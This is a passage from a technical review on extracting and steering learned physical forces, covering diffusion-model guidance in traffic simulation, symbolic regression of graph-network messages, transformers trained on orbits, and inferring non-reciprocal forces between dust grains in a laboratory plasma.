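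A hand-written force describes how a system behaves, so it can be correct or incorrect. In *Latent Field Discovery in Interacting Dynamical Systems with Neural Fields*, Kofinas et al. (2023) trained models to separate the forces between objects, which depend on their relative states, from an external field that acts on every object according to where it is. In a simulation, an experimenter knows the field and can check whether the model has found it. The physical corrections that chemists add to learned models of atoms are also forces in this sense. But if a user adds a preference for charged particles to stay near the centre, no measurement of the particles could reveal the correct weight for it. The user chooses the weight according to how much departure from the learned behaviour is acceptable.

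This limits what NIIP contributes to the test of extending by hand. In the worked example, the added repulsion could be checked against a correct result, a net pull of 0.6, but NIIP's added terms have no correct result to match. Its measurements show only that motion changes in the intended direction, which is the weakest grade of evidence.

### Steering generators that have no separate parts

Hand-written terms also work on models that aren't designed to have separate parts. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from recorded trajectories, and generates a new one by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. At each step, the user can also shift the trajectory in the direction that lowers a hand-written cost function, a technique called guidance. *Direct Preference Optimization-Enhanced Multi-Guided Diffusion Model for Traffic Scenario Generation* (Yu, Kim and colleagues, 2025)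 credits Diffuser, a planning model from 2022, with great progress towards controlling learned trajectories in this way. Comas Massagué and colleagues found that NIIP's twenty-step forecasting error on basketball was about 30% lower than Diffuser's, but they did not compare how well the two follow hand-written terms.

Guidance requires only that the model generate its output in small steps that the gradient of an added goal can correct. A single network that handles the whole scene, with no separate potentials for pairs of objects, can therefore respond to added goals in the same way as NIIP, so NIIP's response is not evidence that its learned potentials are disentangled.

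*One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), a paper on driving, uses twenty denoising steps instead of the ten in earlier work, to allow more corrections. It guides positions because this is more stable than guiding velocities or accelerations directly. Braking and swerving then follow from the corrected path. Following a slope can lead only to nearby improvements, so *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) explores different regions of possible trajectories and uses the slope within each.

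Even good guidance only biases a generator towards avoiding collisions and does not guarantee that it avoids them, as *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns. This is a problem for simulations meant to test safety.

### The cost of obedience in simulated traffic

Traffic researchers have measured how much hand-written terms reduce realism, which NIIP's developers did not. Yu and colleagues trained a diffusion model on recorded urban driving and guided it with four rules, two of which resemble NIIP's goal and speed terms. They scored realism by average acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), where lower values mean smoother driving. Without guidance or access to the recorded future, the model scored 2.0. A rule against collisions reduced the share of vehicles colliding from 8.0% to 2.5% and left the score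 almost unchanged at 2.1. With a rule against leaving the road, the score was 2.2. But it rose to 3.2 when the cars had to reach a waypoint and to 3.5 when they had to keep to a target speed.

A likely reason is that recorded drivers already avoid collisions and stay on the road, so those two rules mostly reinforce what the model has learned, whereas a waypoint or target speed may require something the driver would not have done. *RiskFlow* (2026) fits this explanation. It reports that guidance to keep vehicles on the road cut the off-road rate from 5.19 to 2.23 in a diffusion version of its traffic generator with ten controlled vehicles, and generally brought the trajectories closer to the recorded ones. NIIP's goal and speed terms probably move trajectories further from learned behaviour, as a waypoint or target speed can, since nothing draws charges to the centre of their box.

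Phoolari, Kara and colleagues (2026), in *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation*, came closest to repeating NIIP's measurements at three strengths while also measuring realism. They guided some simulated vehicles to pursue the car under test, then compared the distributions of acceleration and jerk in generated and real traffic. A larger distance between the distributions means less realistic motion.

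| Pursuit weight | Collisions with the pursued car | Pursuers leaving the road | Distance from real accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.9% | 2.8% | 0.53 |
| 30 | 33.6% | 3.9% | 0.58 |
| 60 | 47.8% | 5.8% | 0.66 |

As the guidance grew stronger, the pursuers followed it more closely and drove less realistically. The step size also doubled between the first row and the last, so the weight alone does not account for the change. With milder guidance against collisions and off-road driving, realism worsened only from 0.46 to 0.51. A difference that small is hard to tell from chance, because the unguided score varied by about 0.11 between runs.

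Retraining can sometimes improve the trade-off between following the rules and smoothness. Yu and colleagues retrained their model to favour samples that followed the rules better. For the collision and off-road rules together, violations fell by 17% with no loss of smoothness. When they added the target speed, violations fell by 9%, but the smoothness score worsened from 3.4 to 3.8. Retraining also loses the main advantage of a hand-written term, which is that the user can add it to a finished model.

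### Measuring obedience and interactions together

The traffic measures would not be enough for NIIP. They pool the accelerations of all vehicles, so a driver could stop reacting to a neighbour without changing the score much, as long as the accelerations still looked ordinary. Some loss of realism is also unavoidable when a car is asked to chase another, because most cars don't drive that way.

Simulated charges allow a better test, because the experimenter knows the force between every pair. The goal term corrects each particle according to its own path. Two particles that stay close together receive nearly the same correction, so the term should hardly affect how they move relative to each other. An experimenter could select such pairs in the generated scenes, calculate their relative acceleration, and compare it with the acceleration that the simulator's electric forces would produce.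 Repeating this at each strength of the goal term would give an interaction error to compare with the distance to the goal. If that error stayed at the level NIIP has without the goal term while the particles moved towards the centre, the addition would have left the learned interactions intact.

For the whole scene, the experimenter could subtract the true electric forces from the generated accelerations, leaving the extra push each particle would need to follow its generated path. A numerical optimiser could then use the simulator to find the smallest total push that achieves the same mean squared distance to the goal, such as 0.389. If NIIP's paths needed much more than this minimum, the model would have distorted the physics more than the goal required. The comparison depends on how the experimenter measures the size of a push, and it must exclude collisions with the walls, where accelerations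 are briefly very large.

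## Reading force laws out of a graph network

Graph networks that predict accelerations are easier to interpret than NIIP's trajectory energies because they add up messages, just as forces are added in mechanics. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) used this similarity to extract explicit formulas for force laws from trained networks. The method depends on keeping the messages small during training. Networks with large messages often predict just as well, but their messages do not resemble forces.

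### From a trained network to a formula

Cranmer and colleagues train a graph network to predict each particle's acceleration from the current state of all the particles, including their masses and charges. During training, they limit how much information the network's messages carry. They then record the inputs and outputs of the pair function and the node function, and run symbolic regression on each separately. Finally, they replace the neural networks with the resulting formulas and refit the constants to the original data, because every round of fitting adds some error.

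They tested this on simulations of four or eight particles in two or three dimensions, with forces that included springs, electric charges, and attractions that weaken as $1/r$ or $1/r^2$. For each force they trained four versions of the network. The unrestricted version used messages of 100 numbers. The bottleneck version used messages with only as many numbers as the force has components, which is two in two dimensions and three in three. The third kept all 100 numbers but added their average absolute size to the training loss. This L1 penalty shrinks unneeded numbers towards zero. The fourth, called KL, added noise to the messages and penalised any component that departed from a standard bell curve.

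### Why a narrow message has to be a force

Consider a particle $i$ of mass 1 and hold its state fixed, so that the node function depends only on the summed message. Call this dependence $g_i$, and suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles. With a single neighbour $j$, the output must equal the force $F_{ij}$. With a second neighbour $k$, it must equal the sum of both forces:

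$$g_i(m_{ij}) = F_{ij}, \qquad g_i(m_{ij} + m_{ik}) = F_{ij} + F_{ik} = g_i(m_{ij}) + g_i(m_{ik})$$

A continuous function that respects addition in this way is linear, so $g_i$ multiplies the message by some matrix $B_i$. If the message has as many components as the force, and forces can point in any direction, the matrix has an inverse:

$$m_{ij} = B_i^{-1} F_{ij}$$

The message is then a linear transformation of the true force, such as a rotation or a stretch. In two dimensions, for example, the two numbers in a message might be $2F_x + F_y$ and $F_x - F_y$. Anyone who knows these combinations can solve for the force.

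When messages have 100 components, the map from message to prediction has no inverse. In a two-dimensional system, a message can vary in 98 independent directions without affecting the prediction, so its components along those directions can take any values.

Perfect prediction for any number of particles is a strong assumption, since a network usually trains on a fixed number. In an earlier paper that first sketched the derivation, *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019) describe how a network with wide messages can "cheat" if its pair function copies each sender's properties into the message and leaves the node function to compute the forces. They trained networks on four or six bodies and tested them on other numbers. When they added bodies, the error rose steeply for networks whose messages were wider than the force, and much less for those with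 narrow messages.

A milder version of the problem affects even the successful formulas, which often contain a small added constant such as −0.038. If every particle in training has three neighbours, the node function can learn to subtract three times this constant. With a fourth neighbour, the correction would be slightly wrong.

The derivation also implies that two networks trained on the same data will generally learn different matrices, so one network's node function would process the other's messages incorrectly after a swap. An experimenter could estimate a conversion by comparing the messages both networks compute for the same pairs, but Cranmer and colleagues did not try swaps.

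### Similar prediction errors, very different messages

To test the derivation, Cranmer and colleagues took the two or three message components that varied most and fitted each with a weighted sum of the true force components. R² is the fraction of the variation in the message that the force accounts for. The table lists R² beside each network's average error in predicting acceleration. These errors are comparable only within a row.

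| Force | R², unrestricted | R², bottleneck | R², L1 | Error, unrestricted | Error, bottleneck | Error, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| Springs, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.090 |
| $1/r$, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.077 | 0.069 | 0.079 |
| $1/r$, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.055 |
| $1/r^2$, 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
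| $1/r^2$, 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Charges, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 49 | 50 | 52 |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 1.2 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Prediction error is almost useless for judging whether the messages are forces. For springs in the plane, the unrestricted and L1 networks differ by about 4% in error, but R² is 0.032 for the unrestricted network and 1 for the L1 network. For charges in three dimensions, the network with the lowest error has the least force-like messages.

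The low scores of the unrestricted networks mean that someone who inspects the largest components of their messages will not find the force. It could still be in the messages, spread over the 97 or 98 components left out of the fit.

Cranmer and colleagues do not explain why the L1 penalty fails for charges. One possibility is that the message contains the sender's electric field, which the node function multiplies by the receiver's charge. The simulated charges were randomly +1 or −1, so this message would equal the force for half of the receivers and its negative for the other half, giving an R² near zero. The penalty would be the same for either message, because the field and the force have the same magnitude. But the bottleneck networks could also have learned the field and still learned something close to the force, so this can be only part of the explanation. Fitting the messages separately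 for positive and negative receivers would test this possibility.

The formula search mostly agreed with the R² scores. It recovered the correct law from all eight bottleneck networks, from the six L1 networks that did not involve charges, and from none of the unrestricted ones. The KL networks are harder to interpret. Their error on springs in the plane was 1.7, more than 35 times that of the other networks, yet the search recovered the spring law from them. It also recovered the law for springs in three dimensions, where the R² was only 0.214. Whether a law counts as readable depends partly on the search, because in another attempt at the three-dimensional case, a different search program returned $0.57\Delta y + 0.32\Delta z$, a pull that grows with distance but has no rest length.

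These results are middle-grade evidence for reading, since the recovered laws match the ground truth. The strongest grade would also require measuring how well the formulas predict the motion of particles under combined forces.

The approach also works for energies. Cranmer and colleagues trained a network whose total energy, unlike NIIP's, is a plain sum of one number per pair and one per particle, and calculated the motion from the slopes of that energy. For charges, the search found a pair energy of $0.0019\,q_1q_2/r$ plus terms that depend only on the charges. Those extra terms don't change with position, so they don't affect the motion and can't be ruled out from the data.

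### Two small searches in place of one large one

Symbolic regression could in principle work on the recorded motion directly, without a neural network, but it would have to search far more candidates. Suppose a quantity has the form $f\big(\sum_j g(x_j)\big)$ and there are a billion possible formulas for each of $f$ and $g$. A direct search has to test them in pairs, because the correct $g$ fits badly when combined with a wrong $f$, and there are $10^9 \times 10^9 = 10^{18}$ pairs. A trained network provides separate inputs and outputs for each function, so two searches of $10^9$ formulas are enough. At a million candidates per second, the two searches would take about 33 minutes, and the direct search about 32,000 years.

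In practice, programs that search for formulas try only some of the possibilities. Eureqa, the program Cranmer and colleagues mainly used, mutates and recombines formulas and keeps those that are short and accurate. When they ran it on raw data from six bodies, it returned a meaningless expression that fitted the data poorly.

The search returns the best formula at each level of complexity, and someone has to choose among them. Cranmer and colleagues chose the formula at which the error falls by the largest factor per added symbol. For the $1/r$ force in the plane, the candidates included these:

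| Complexity | Formula for one message component | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $-15.6\,m_2\Delta x / r^2$ | 7.93 |
| 14 | $(10.7\,\Delta y - 15.5\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2$ | 2.48 |
| 16 | $(4.59\,m_2\Delta y - 15.5\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2$ | 0.47 |
| 18 | The same form with an added constant | 0.42 |

The step to complexity 16 reduces the error more than fivefold, and the next step reduces it by only a tenth, so the rule selects the third formula. This formula is a weighted sum of $m_2\Delta x/r^2$ and $m_2\Delta y/r^2$, the two components of a $1/r$ attraction towards a body of mass $m_2$, as the derivation predicts.

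The search can only find laws that its inputs allow it to express. *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) reports a search for a potential that depends on the positions of three bodies at once. When the inputs included the angles of the triangle formed by the bodies, the search recovered the potential exactly. With only the three distances between the bodies, the best formula reached an R² of about 0.4 and contained no angles, even though the distances determine them. The formula for the angles in terms of distances was presumably too long for the search to find. The study first ran the search on the true potential to check that its settings could find the right answer.

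Separate fitting also works outside particle mechanics. *Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies it to a network trained on heat flow and recovers the exact rule of a standard numerical method from the network's two functions.

### A formula that outperforms its own network

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known law. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how much denser than average the surroundings of a halo are. Their graph network used the masses, positions and velocities of the halo and its neighbours within about 150 million light years. After training with the L1 penalty, only one of its 100 message components still varied noticeably. The search produced the formula

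$$\hat\delta_i = a + \frac{S_i}{b + c\,M_i}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_j + d}{(r_{ij}/\ell)^{p} + k}$$

where $\hat\delta_i$ is the predicted excess density of halo $i$, $M$ is mass, $r_{ij}$ is the distance between two halos, and $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$, $k$, $\ell$ and $p$ are fitted constants. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand, which adds up the mass within a fixed radius. The two have more in common than it seems. The fitted exponent $p$ is about 20, so a neighbour's weight stays nearly constant up to a certain distance and then falls almost to zero. In effect, the new formula also sums over neighbours within a radius, but it chooses the radius from the data, counts each neighbour partly regardless of its mass, and uses the halo's own mass differently.

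The more important test was on unfamiliar data. The researchers removed the densest 20% of halos, trained a new network on the rest and extracted a formula of the same form. On the halos used for training, the network's error was 0.063 and the formula's was 0.081. On the excluded dense halos, the network's error rose to 0.142, while the formula's rose only to 0.089. The network had evidently fitted details of the training data that did not apply to the dense halos, and the formula was too short to capture those details.

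This is good evidence that the formula is useful, but nobody can check whether it is correct because there is no known law to compare it with. Cranmer and colleagues also do not give the hand-designed formula's error on the dense halos. If that error barely rose too, the advantage would come from using any short formula rather than from extracting one from a network.

### Pruned messages and live formulas

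A bottleneck requires the researcher to know the dimension of the force in advance. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) replaces the bottleneck with pruning. Training starts with wide messages, and at intervals the program switches off the components that vary least across about 10,000 sample inputs. In the experiments, pruning ended at two components, the known dimension of the simulated systems, so the results don't show that pruning would find an unknown dimension.

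Tan and colleagues repeated the particle experiments in two dimensions with four forces, which gives eight message components per version of the network. The search found the correct form for all eight with either a bottleneck or pruning, six with the L1 penalty, four with KL, and four with no restriction. The 2020 study had no successes with unrestricted networks. However, the criterion was lenient. For springs, both components read from the unrestricted network described the force in the same direction, so together they gave only half of the law. Prediction error was again a poor guide to which networks could be read. For charges, it was 18.2 for the unrestricted network and 19.4 for the pruned one.

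They also noticed that the formulas for the $1/r$ and $1/r^2$ forces leave out the mass of the receiving particle. The pair function had learned the acceleration that each neighbour causes, not the force. The predictions are the same either way, because the node function can divide by the mass or leave the message as it is. But if someone moved a pair function that outputs accelerations into a network whose node function divides by mass, a particle of mass 2 would accelerate half as much as it should.

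The SymTorch software can also put a formula into a working network and continue training the parts around it. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this on the Lorenz system, a standard three-variable example of chaos, after mixing its variables into ten observed quantities. On later parts of the trajectory used for training, the original network had a mean squared error of 8.2. Replacing its core with formulas raised the error to 15.7, and retraining the surrounding layers lowered it to 12.7. But on 200 trajectories with other starting points, both versions with formulas were substantially more accurate than the original network.

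The pattern resembles the dark matter result, except that here the true equations are known. The extracted formulas differ from these equations, partly because the network uses its own coordinates and partly because it learned the dynamics only approximately. A formula can therefore extrapolate better than its network without being the true law.

### Newton's law from thirty years of orbits

Building more mechanics into the network removes some of this freedom. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a graph network on 30 years of trajectories of 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. The network computes one force for each pair and applies it to the two bodies in opposite directions. It then divides the total force on each body by a number learned for that body. This number has to serve as the mass, so the pair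 function can't learn accelerations instead of forces. They fixed the Sun's number at 1 to set the scale.

The search on the pair function returned Newton's law of gravitation. Lemos and colleagues refitted the masses using this formula and obtained nearly the true values. They then used the formula in place of the network, and it predicted the orbits far more accurately.

Tests on real data are still unusual. Jespersen found that only one in six articles on graph networks in astrophysics, excluding those on instrumentation, goes beyond simulations. Other researchers have since applied similar methods to laboratory recordings of charged dust and to simulated neurons.

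### Accurate orbits without a force law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied whether a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, learns gravity from orbits. They trained one with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each given as a sequence of positions. Its predictions were excellent, with an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

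A transformer has no pair function from which to read a force. Vafa and colleagues instead trained it further to output the strength of the force on a planet, using examples from 9,000 systems and two moments from each of the 1,000 test systems. They then ran symbolic regression on its outputs for five random samples. Each sample produced a different formula, and none resembled Newton's law. One of them, $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, does not contain the distance. As a control, they gave the true masses and positions to a simple predictor that copies from the most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from this predictor's outputs in all five samples, so the regression method did not cause the transformer's poor results.

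The simulations ignored the pull between planets, and each planet was far lighter than its sun, so an orbit contained almost no information about the planet's own mass. The force depends on that mass, so the task was arguably unfair. Vafa and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both masses affect the motion. The search still returned an incorrect force, proportional to $m_1 e^{-r}$.

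Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to how the transformer's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were adjacent. It learned this imperfectly, and without accurate distances it could hardly compute a force. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training to keep long predictions stable, and varied how many past positions the transformer could see.

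With 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9, but recovered the size and shape of the elliptical orbit with about 0.998. With only two positions the result reversed, and the R² for the force rose to about 0.999. The standard formula for stepping an orbit forward makes this unsurprising:

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

A network given two positions is missing only the acceleration $a_t$, so it has to compute $a_t$ to predict accurately. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and follow the curve. The ellipse method was more accurate because it is less sensitive to noise, so in this case making the force readable meant losing some predictive accuracy. The result falls short of recovering Newton's law, because every simulation used the same strength of gravity, which makes the force a function of position alone, and because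 a probe finds only quantities that the researcher already thought to look for.

### How much the architecture decides

The two sets of experiments differ in much more than architecture, so they don't show that graph networks learn forces and transformers don't. Cranmer and colleagues gave their graph networks the masses as inputs and trained them on accelerations, which are forces divided by mass. The transformer of Vafa and colleagues received only positions and had to infer the rest.

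Comparisons within one architecture are more informative. The unrestricted and bottleneck graph networks had the same data, inputs and targets, and differed only in message width. Liu and colleagues' transformers differed only in how much of the past they had access to. In both cases, the force became readable when the design removed convenient alternatives to computing it. This happened in a transformer as well as a graph network, and the unrestricted network shows that a graph structure alone was not enough.

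Such designs require the researcher to know something about the force law beforehand. The bottleneck works because the simulated forces act between pairs, add up, and have two or three components. If a real force depended on three bodies at once, a network that sends messages only between pairs might still predict well in the situations it trained on, and the search could return a simple pairwise formula even though the true law can't be written as one.

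## Inferring forces between charged dust grains in a laboratory plasma

Physicists have only approximate theories of the forces between dust grains floating in a plasma, a gas containing free ions and electrons. In *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*, Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2025) inferred these forces from recordings of real grains. They could not compare the result with a known law, as researchers can when they recover a spring law or Newton's law from a network, so they estimated each grain's mass in two different ways and checked that the estimates agreed.

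### Grains that push on each other unequally

The experiments used 9 to 18 plastic spheres as dust grains, mostly 8 to 13 micrometres across, in a chamber of thin argon gas. A radio-frequency voltage on a metal disc turns some of the gas into plasma. Each grain picks up roughly 10,000 surplus electrons, and the disc, also negatively charged, repels the grain strongly enough to hold it about 4 mm above the surface. A magnet inside the disc makes the plasma's ions swirl, and they drag the grains around. With fewer than about nine grains, the system tended to settle into a rotating crystal, in which the distances between grains barely change, so their motion gives little information about how force depends on distance. A laser sheet swept through the grains 200 times a second while a camera took about 40 images per sweep, giving the grains' positions in three dimensions.

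Ions also stream down past the grains at more than 2 km per second. Each grain deflects the stream and leaves a region of extra positive charge beneath it, called an ion wake. If one grain floats lower than another, the upper grain repels it but the upper grain's wake attracts it. The upper grain is further from the lower one's wake and is mostly repelled. The forces between the two grains therefore need not be equal and opposite, and physicists call them non-reciprocal. Momentum is still conserved overall because the ions carry the difference, but a model that tracks only the grains can't be built on Newton's third law. The orbit model of Lemos and colleagues, which applied equal and opposite forces to each pair of bodies, could not have represented these forces.

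### Three networks for three kinds of force

The model describes the horizontal acceleration $a_i$ of grain $i$ as a sum of three terms:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \neq i} f_{ij}\,\hat\rho_{ij} + f_i^{\text{env}} - \gamma_i v_i$$

Here $\hat\rho_{ij}$ is the horizontal direction from grain $j$ to grain $i$, and $v_i$ is the horizontal velocity. A separate small network computes each unknown quantity, and the three networks train together.

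| Network | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Pair interaction | Horizontal distance, both heights, both size labels | Push or pull $f_{ij}$ |
| Environment | Position and size label of one grain | Horizontal force $f_i^{\text{env}}$, from trapping and swirling ions |
| Drag | Size label of one grain | Drag coefficient $\gamma_i$ |

The pair network receives the distance between two grains and their heights, but not their horizontal positions, so its output can't depend on where in the plane the pair is. Height matters because both the charge on a grain and the effect of the wakes vary with it. A wake lies directly below its grain, so the horizontal force still points along the line between the two grains, and the model has to learn only the force's strength and sign.

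Earlier methods for experimental recordings treated all particles as identical and inferred an average force. Here the heaviest grains had about four times the mass of the lightest, and the researchers didn't know the mass of each grain. Heavier grains float lower, so the researchers used each grain's average height over the whole recording as its size label.

The model adds the three terms, so each has units of acceleration. Unlike the graph networks of Cranmer and colleagues, it has no learned node function that could transform the messages. The pair network's output is the force divided by the receiving grain's mass, which later made it possible to extract the masses.

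Calculating accelerations from noisy positions is difficult, because differentiating twice amplifies small tracking errors. Yu and colleagues instead multiplied the motion by a smooth weight $w(t)$ that falls to zero at both ends of a short time window. Integration by parts then moves the derivatives from the data to the weight, whose derivatives are known exactly:

$$\int \ddot{x}\,w\,dt = \int x\,\ddot{w}\,dt$$

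This greatly improved the fit, but it restricted the model to horizontal forces. A grain bobs up and down about twice during the 80-millisecond window, so its vertical acceleration largely averages out. The model can't produce a rollout by itself because the horizontal forces depend on the grains' heights, which it doesn't predict.

### An accurate total

The researchers trained new models for each of five experiments. They cut each recording into ten consecutive parts and trained ten models, each tested on a different part left out of its training data. The average R² for the acceleration ranged from 0.9912 to 0.9963 across the experiments, which corresponds to a typical error of less than 10%. These tests used the same grains under the same conditions as the training data, so they show that the forces were stable over time but don't show that the model works for new grains.

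As the researchers point out, a high R² shows only that the sum of the three terms is right. They gave the networks as few shared inputs as possible to stop one from doing another's work, but this doesn't remove all the freedom. Suppose the pair network wrongly adds a push $k(\rho_i - \rho_j)$ to every pair among $N$ grains, where $\rho_i$ is the horizontal position of grain $i$ measured from the centre of the trap. If the environment network wrongly adds an inward pull of $Nk\rho_i$, the two errors nearly cancel:

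$$\sum_{j \neq i} k(\rho_i - \rho_j) - Nk\rho_i = -Nk\bar\rho$$

The remainder depends only on the grains' average position $\bar\rho$, and is small whenever that position stays near the centre. All ten models could make the same mistake, and the error bars would not reveal it because they are based on the spread between the models. The researchers acknowledge that the error bars do not account for bias in the model.

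### Two estimates of each grain's mass

Theory predicts that the forces between two grains at the same height are equal and opposite. The pair network's two outputs should then differ only because each is divided by a different mass. For one pair of unequal grains, multiplying one output by 2.6 made the two curves coincide over the whole range of distances, which implies that one grain is 2.6 times as heavy as the other. Nothing in the network enforces this match, so it is good evidence that the pair forces are right. The curves also match for two nearly identical grains, but this is much weaker evidence, because swapping two almost equal size labels hardly changes the network's inputs.

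To estimate all the masses at once, Yu and colleagues evaluated the pair network for every pair of grains at the same height and fitted the standard formula for electric repulsion in a plasma:

$$m_i f_{ij} = \frac{q_i q_j}{4\pi\epsilon_0}\,\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{1}{\rho} + \frac{1}{\lambda}\right)e^{-\rho/\lambda}$$

Here $q$ is charge, $m$ is mass, $\rho$ is horizontal distance and $\epsilon_0$ is a physical constant. The screening length $\lambda$ sets how quickly the surrounding plasma weakens the force with distance. The fit cannot determine the overall scale of the masses and charges, because dividing every mass by 4 and every charge by 2 gives the same accelerations. The researchers fixed the scale by setting the average mass of the largest grains to the manufacturer's figure of 1.65 nanograms.

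The other estimate comes from drag. According to Epstein's law for a sphere in thin gas, these grains should have a drag coefficient of

$$\gamma = \frac{12.2\,P}{d}$$

per second, with the pressure $P$ in pascals and the diameter $d$ in micrometres. At 1 pascal, $\gamma$ is 0.95 for a grain 12.8 micrometres across and 1.5 for one 8 micrometres across. The learned drag coefficient therefore gives the diameter, and the known density of the plastic then gives the mass. Mass grows with the cube of the diameter, so an error of 10% in drag produces an error of roughly 30% in mass.

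The two estimates agreed closely across all five experiments and also matched the grain sizes seen under a microscope. This agreement is strong evidence because the estimates use different networks and different physical laws, and an error in the drag is unlikely to coincide with a corresponding error in the pair forces. The estimates are not completely independent, because the networks learned from the same recordings and used the same size labels. Both would therefore tend to rise or fall with a grain's average height even if one were inaccurate, so the agreement between their values is more important than their correlation.

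The agreement is stronger evidence than a plausible-looking result, but weaker than a direct comparison with known forces. It tests the drag and the relative strengths of the pair forces at equal heights, but not the environmental force, and it can miss errors in how the pair force changes with distance. If the false push in the example above were inversely proportional to the receiving grain's mass, the mass ratios would still be correct but the fitted screening length would be wrong.

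To partly fill this gap, the researchers simulated 15 grains with ion wakes and a similar environment, then trained the model on the simulated motion. The model reached an R² of 0.9989 and recovered the grains' known masses and charges well.

The mass comparison also leaves out the non-reciprocal forces, because it assumes both grains are at the same height. When one of two similar grains was 0.15 mm above the other, the learned repulsive force at the shortest distance was about twice as strong on the upper grain as on the lower one. When the height difference doubled, the learned force on the lower grain became attractive. Theory predicts both effects, and earlier experiments measured non-reciprocal forces between dust grains, but neither provides an exact value to compare with the learned force.

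### Charge and screening length

The standard theory of how grains collect charge treats them as small spheres at the same voltage, so charge should be proportional to diameter, and therefore to mass to the power 1/3. Yu and colleagues found powers from 0.30 to 0.80, depending on the experiment. A grain with four times the mass of another should carry 1.6 times the charge under the standard theory, but about three times the charge if the power is 0.80.

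The power increased with gas pressure. Three of the five experiments took place at 1 pascal, so this trend rests on only three pressures, and the number of grains and the plasma conditions also varied. Collisions between ions and gas atoms, which the standard theory ignores, are an obvious possible cause, but they should reduce the charge of large grains and push the power below 1/3. The researchers do not explain the discrepancy. *Infer force laws in many-body dusty plasma systems*, an earlier conference abstract by Yu, Burton and colleagues, reported a single power of 0.74. Using that figure at every pressure would have made some of the charges badly wrong.

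Physicists usually also assume that the screening length depends only on the plasma and is the same for every grain. The fits required a different length for each pair, almost three times as long for some large grains as for some small ones. An earlier experiment on vibrating grains had also found that the screening length increases with grain size. The fitted lengths need more careful interpretation, because the formula leaves out the wakes and differs systematically from the learned force. In the researchers' simulation, adding wakes reduced the fitted length by 35%. The fitted length therefore describes the combined effect of a grain and its wake, and its variation with size doesn't mean that the plasma itself screens large and small grains differently.

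Both results require comparing grains of different sizes at the same height, since the force between two grains more than doubles over 0.2 mm as they sink towards the disc. Methods that study small vibrations around a grain's resting position can't do this, because heavy grains rest lower. The learned model can, but it has to rely on positions that the grains rarely occupy. In the experiment with 15 grains, the researchers compared two small grains with two large ones at a height of 0.03 mm. On average, the small grains were about 0.2 mm above this height and the large ones almost 0.2 mm below it, while the standard deviation of a typical grain's vertical motion was only 0.12 mm. The pair network may therefore have had few examples of two small grains, or two large ones, at that height together.

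The simulation is the best evidence that the method did not create the discrepancies. The researchers gave the simulated grains charges that followed the 1/3 power and a screening length that didn't depend on size. Because the model recovered these charges accurately, they concluded that the departures from the 1/3 power in the real data are "likely real". But the simulated diameters had a standard deviation of only 10% of the mean, so the simulation tested the power less stringently than the wider range of real grain sizes would have.

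### Reuse in another experiment

Yu and colleagues did not move a pair network from one experiment to another. Doing so would require converting the size labels to a common scale, such as the inferred masses, because the same average height can correspond to different masses when the pressure or voltage changes. An experimenter could start with the three experiments at 1 pascal, which had 9, 10 and 13 grains, keep the pair network from one, retrain only the environment and drag networks on another, and compare the accuracy with that of a fully retrained model. The plasma conditions would have to match closely, because even a correct pair network would fail this test if the charges or wakes differed.

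*Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same laboratory, recorded groups of 2, 3, 7 and 18 grains that usually form a rotating crystal but occasionally burst into disordered motion. It cites the learned model as having extracted how the non-reciprocal force depends on distance, but its simulations use a hand-written force instead of the trained networks. This force combines the usual screened repulsion with the force from a cloud of positive charge a fixed distance below each grain.

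The recordings support non-reciprocal forces. The three-grain cluster bobbed up and down as a whole about 14.6 times a second, with a weaker vertical oscillation at about half that rate. The slower rate matched the cluster's horizontal "breathing", in which the grains move apart and together. Equal and opposite forces between grains can't move the centre of the cluster, but wakes can, because grains that come closer together feel a stronger downward pull from each other's wakes. The slower vertical oscillation appeared in simulations with wakes but not in those without. Simulated clusters without wakes could still melt, but only with unrealistically strong random noise.

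This is only indirect support for the learned forces. The slower oscillation is evidence of a vertical force, but the networks had learned only horizontal ones. The three simulated grains also differed in diameter by less than 1%, like the nearly identical grains in the recordings, so the study doesn't test how charge or screening length depends on size. Shu and colleagues could test the learned horizontal force more directly by adjusting it for the new grains and plasma conditions and using it in their simulation instead of the hand-written one. They could then check whether the clusters breathe and melt as they do in the recordings.

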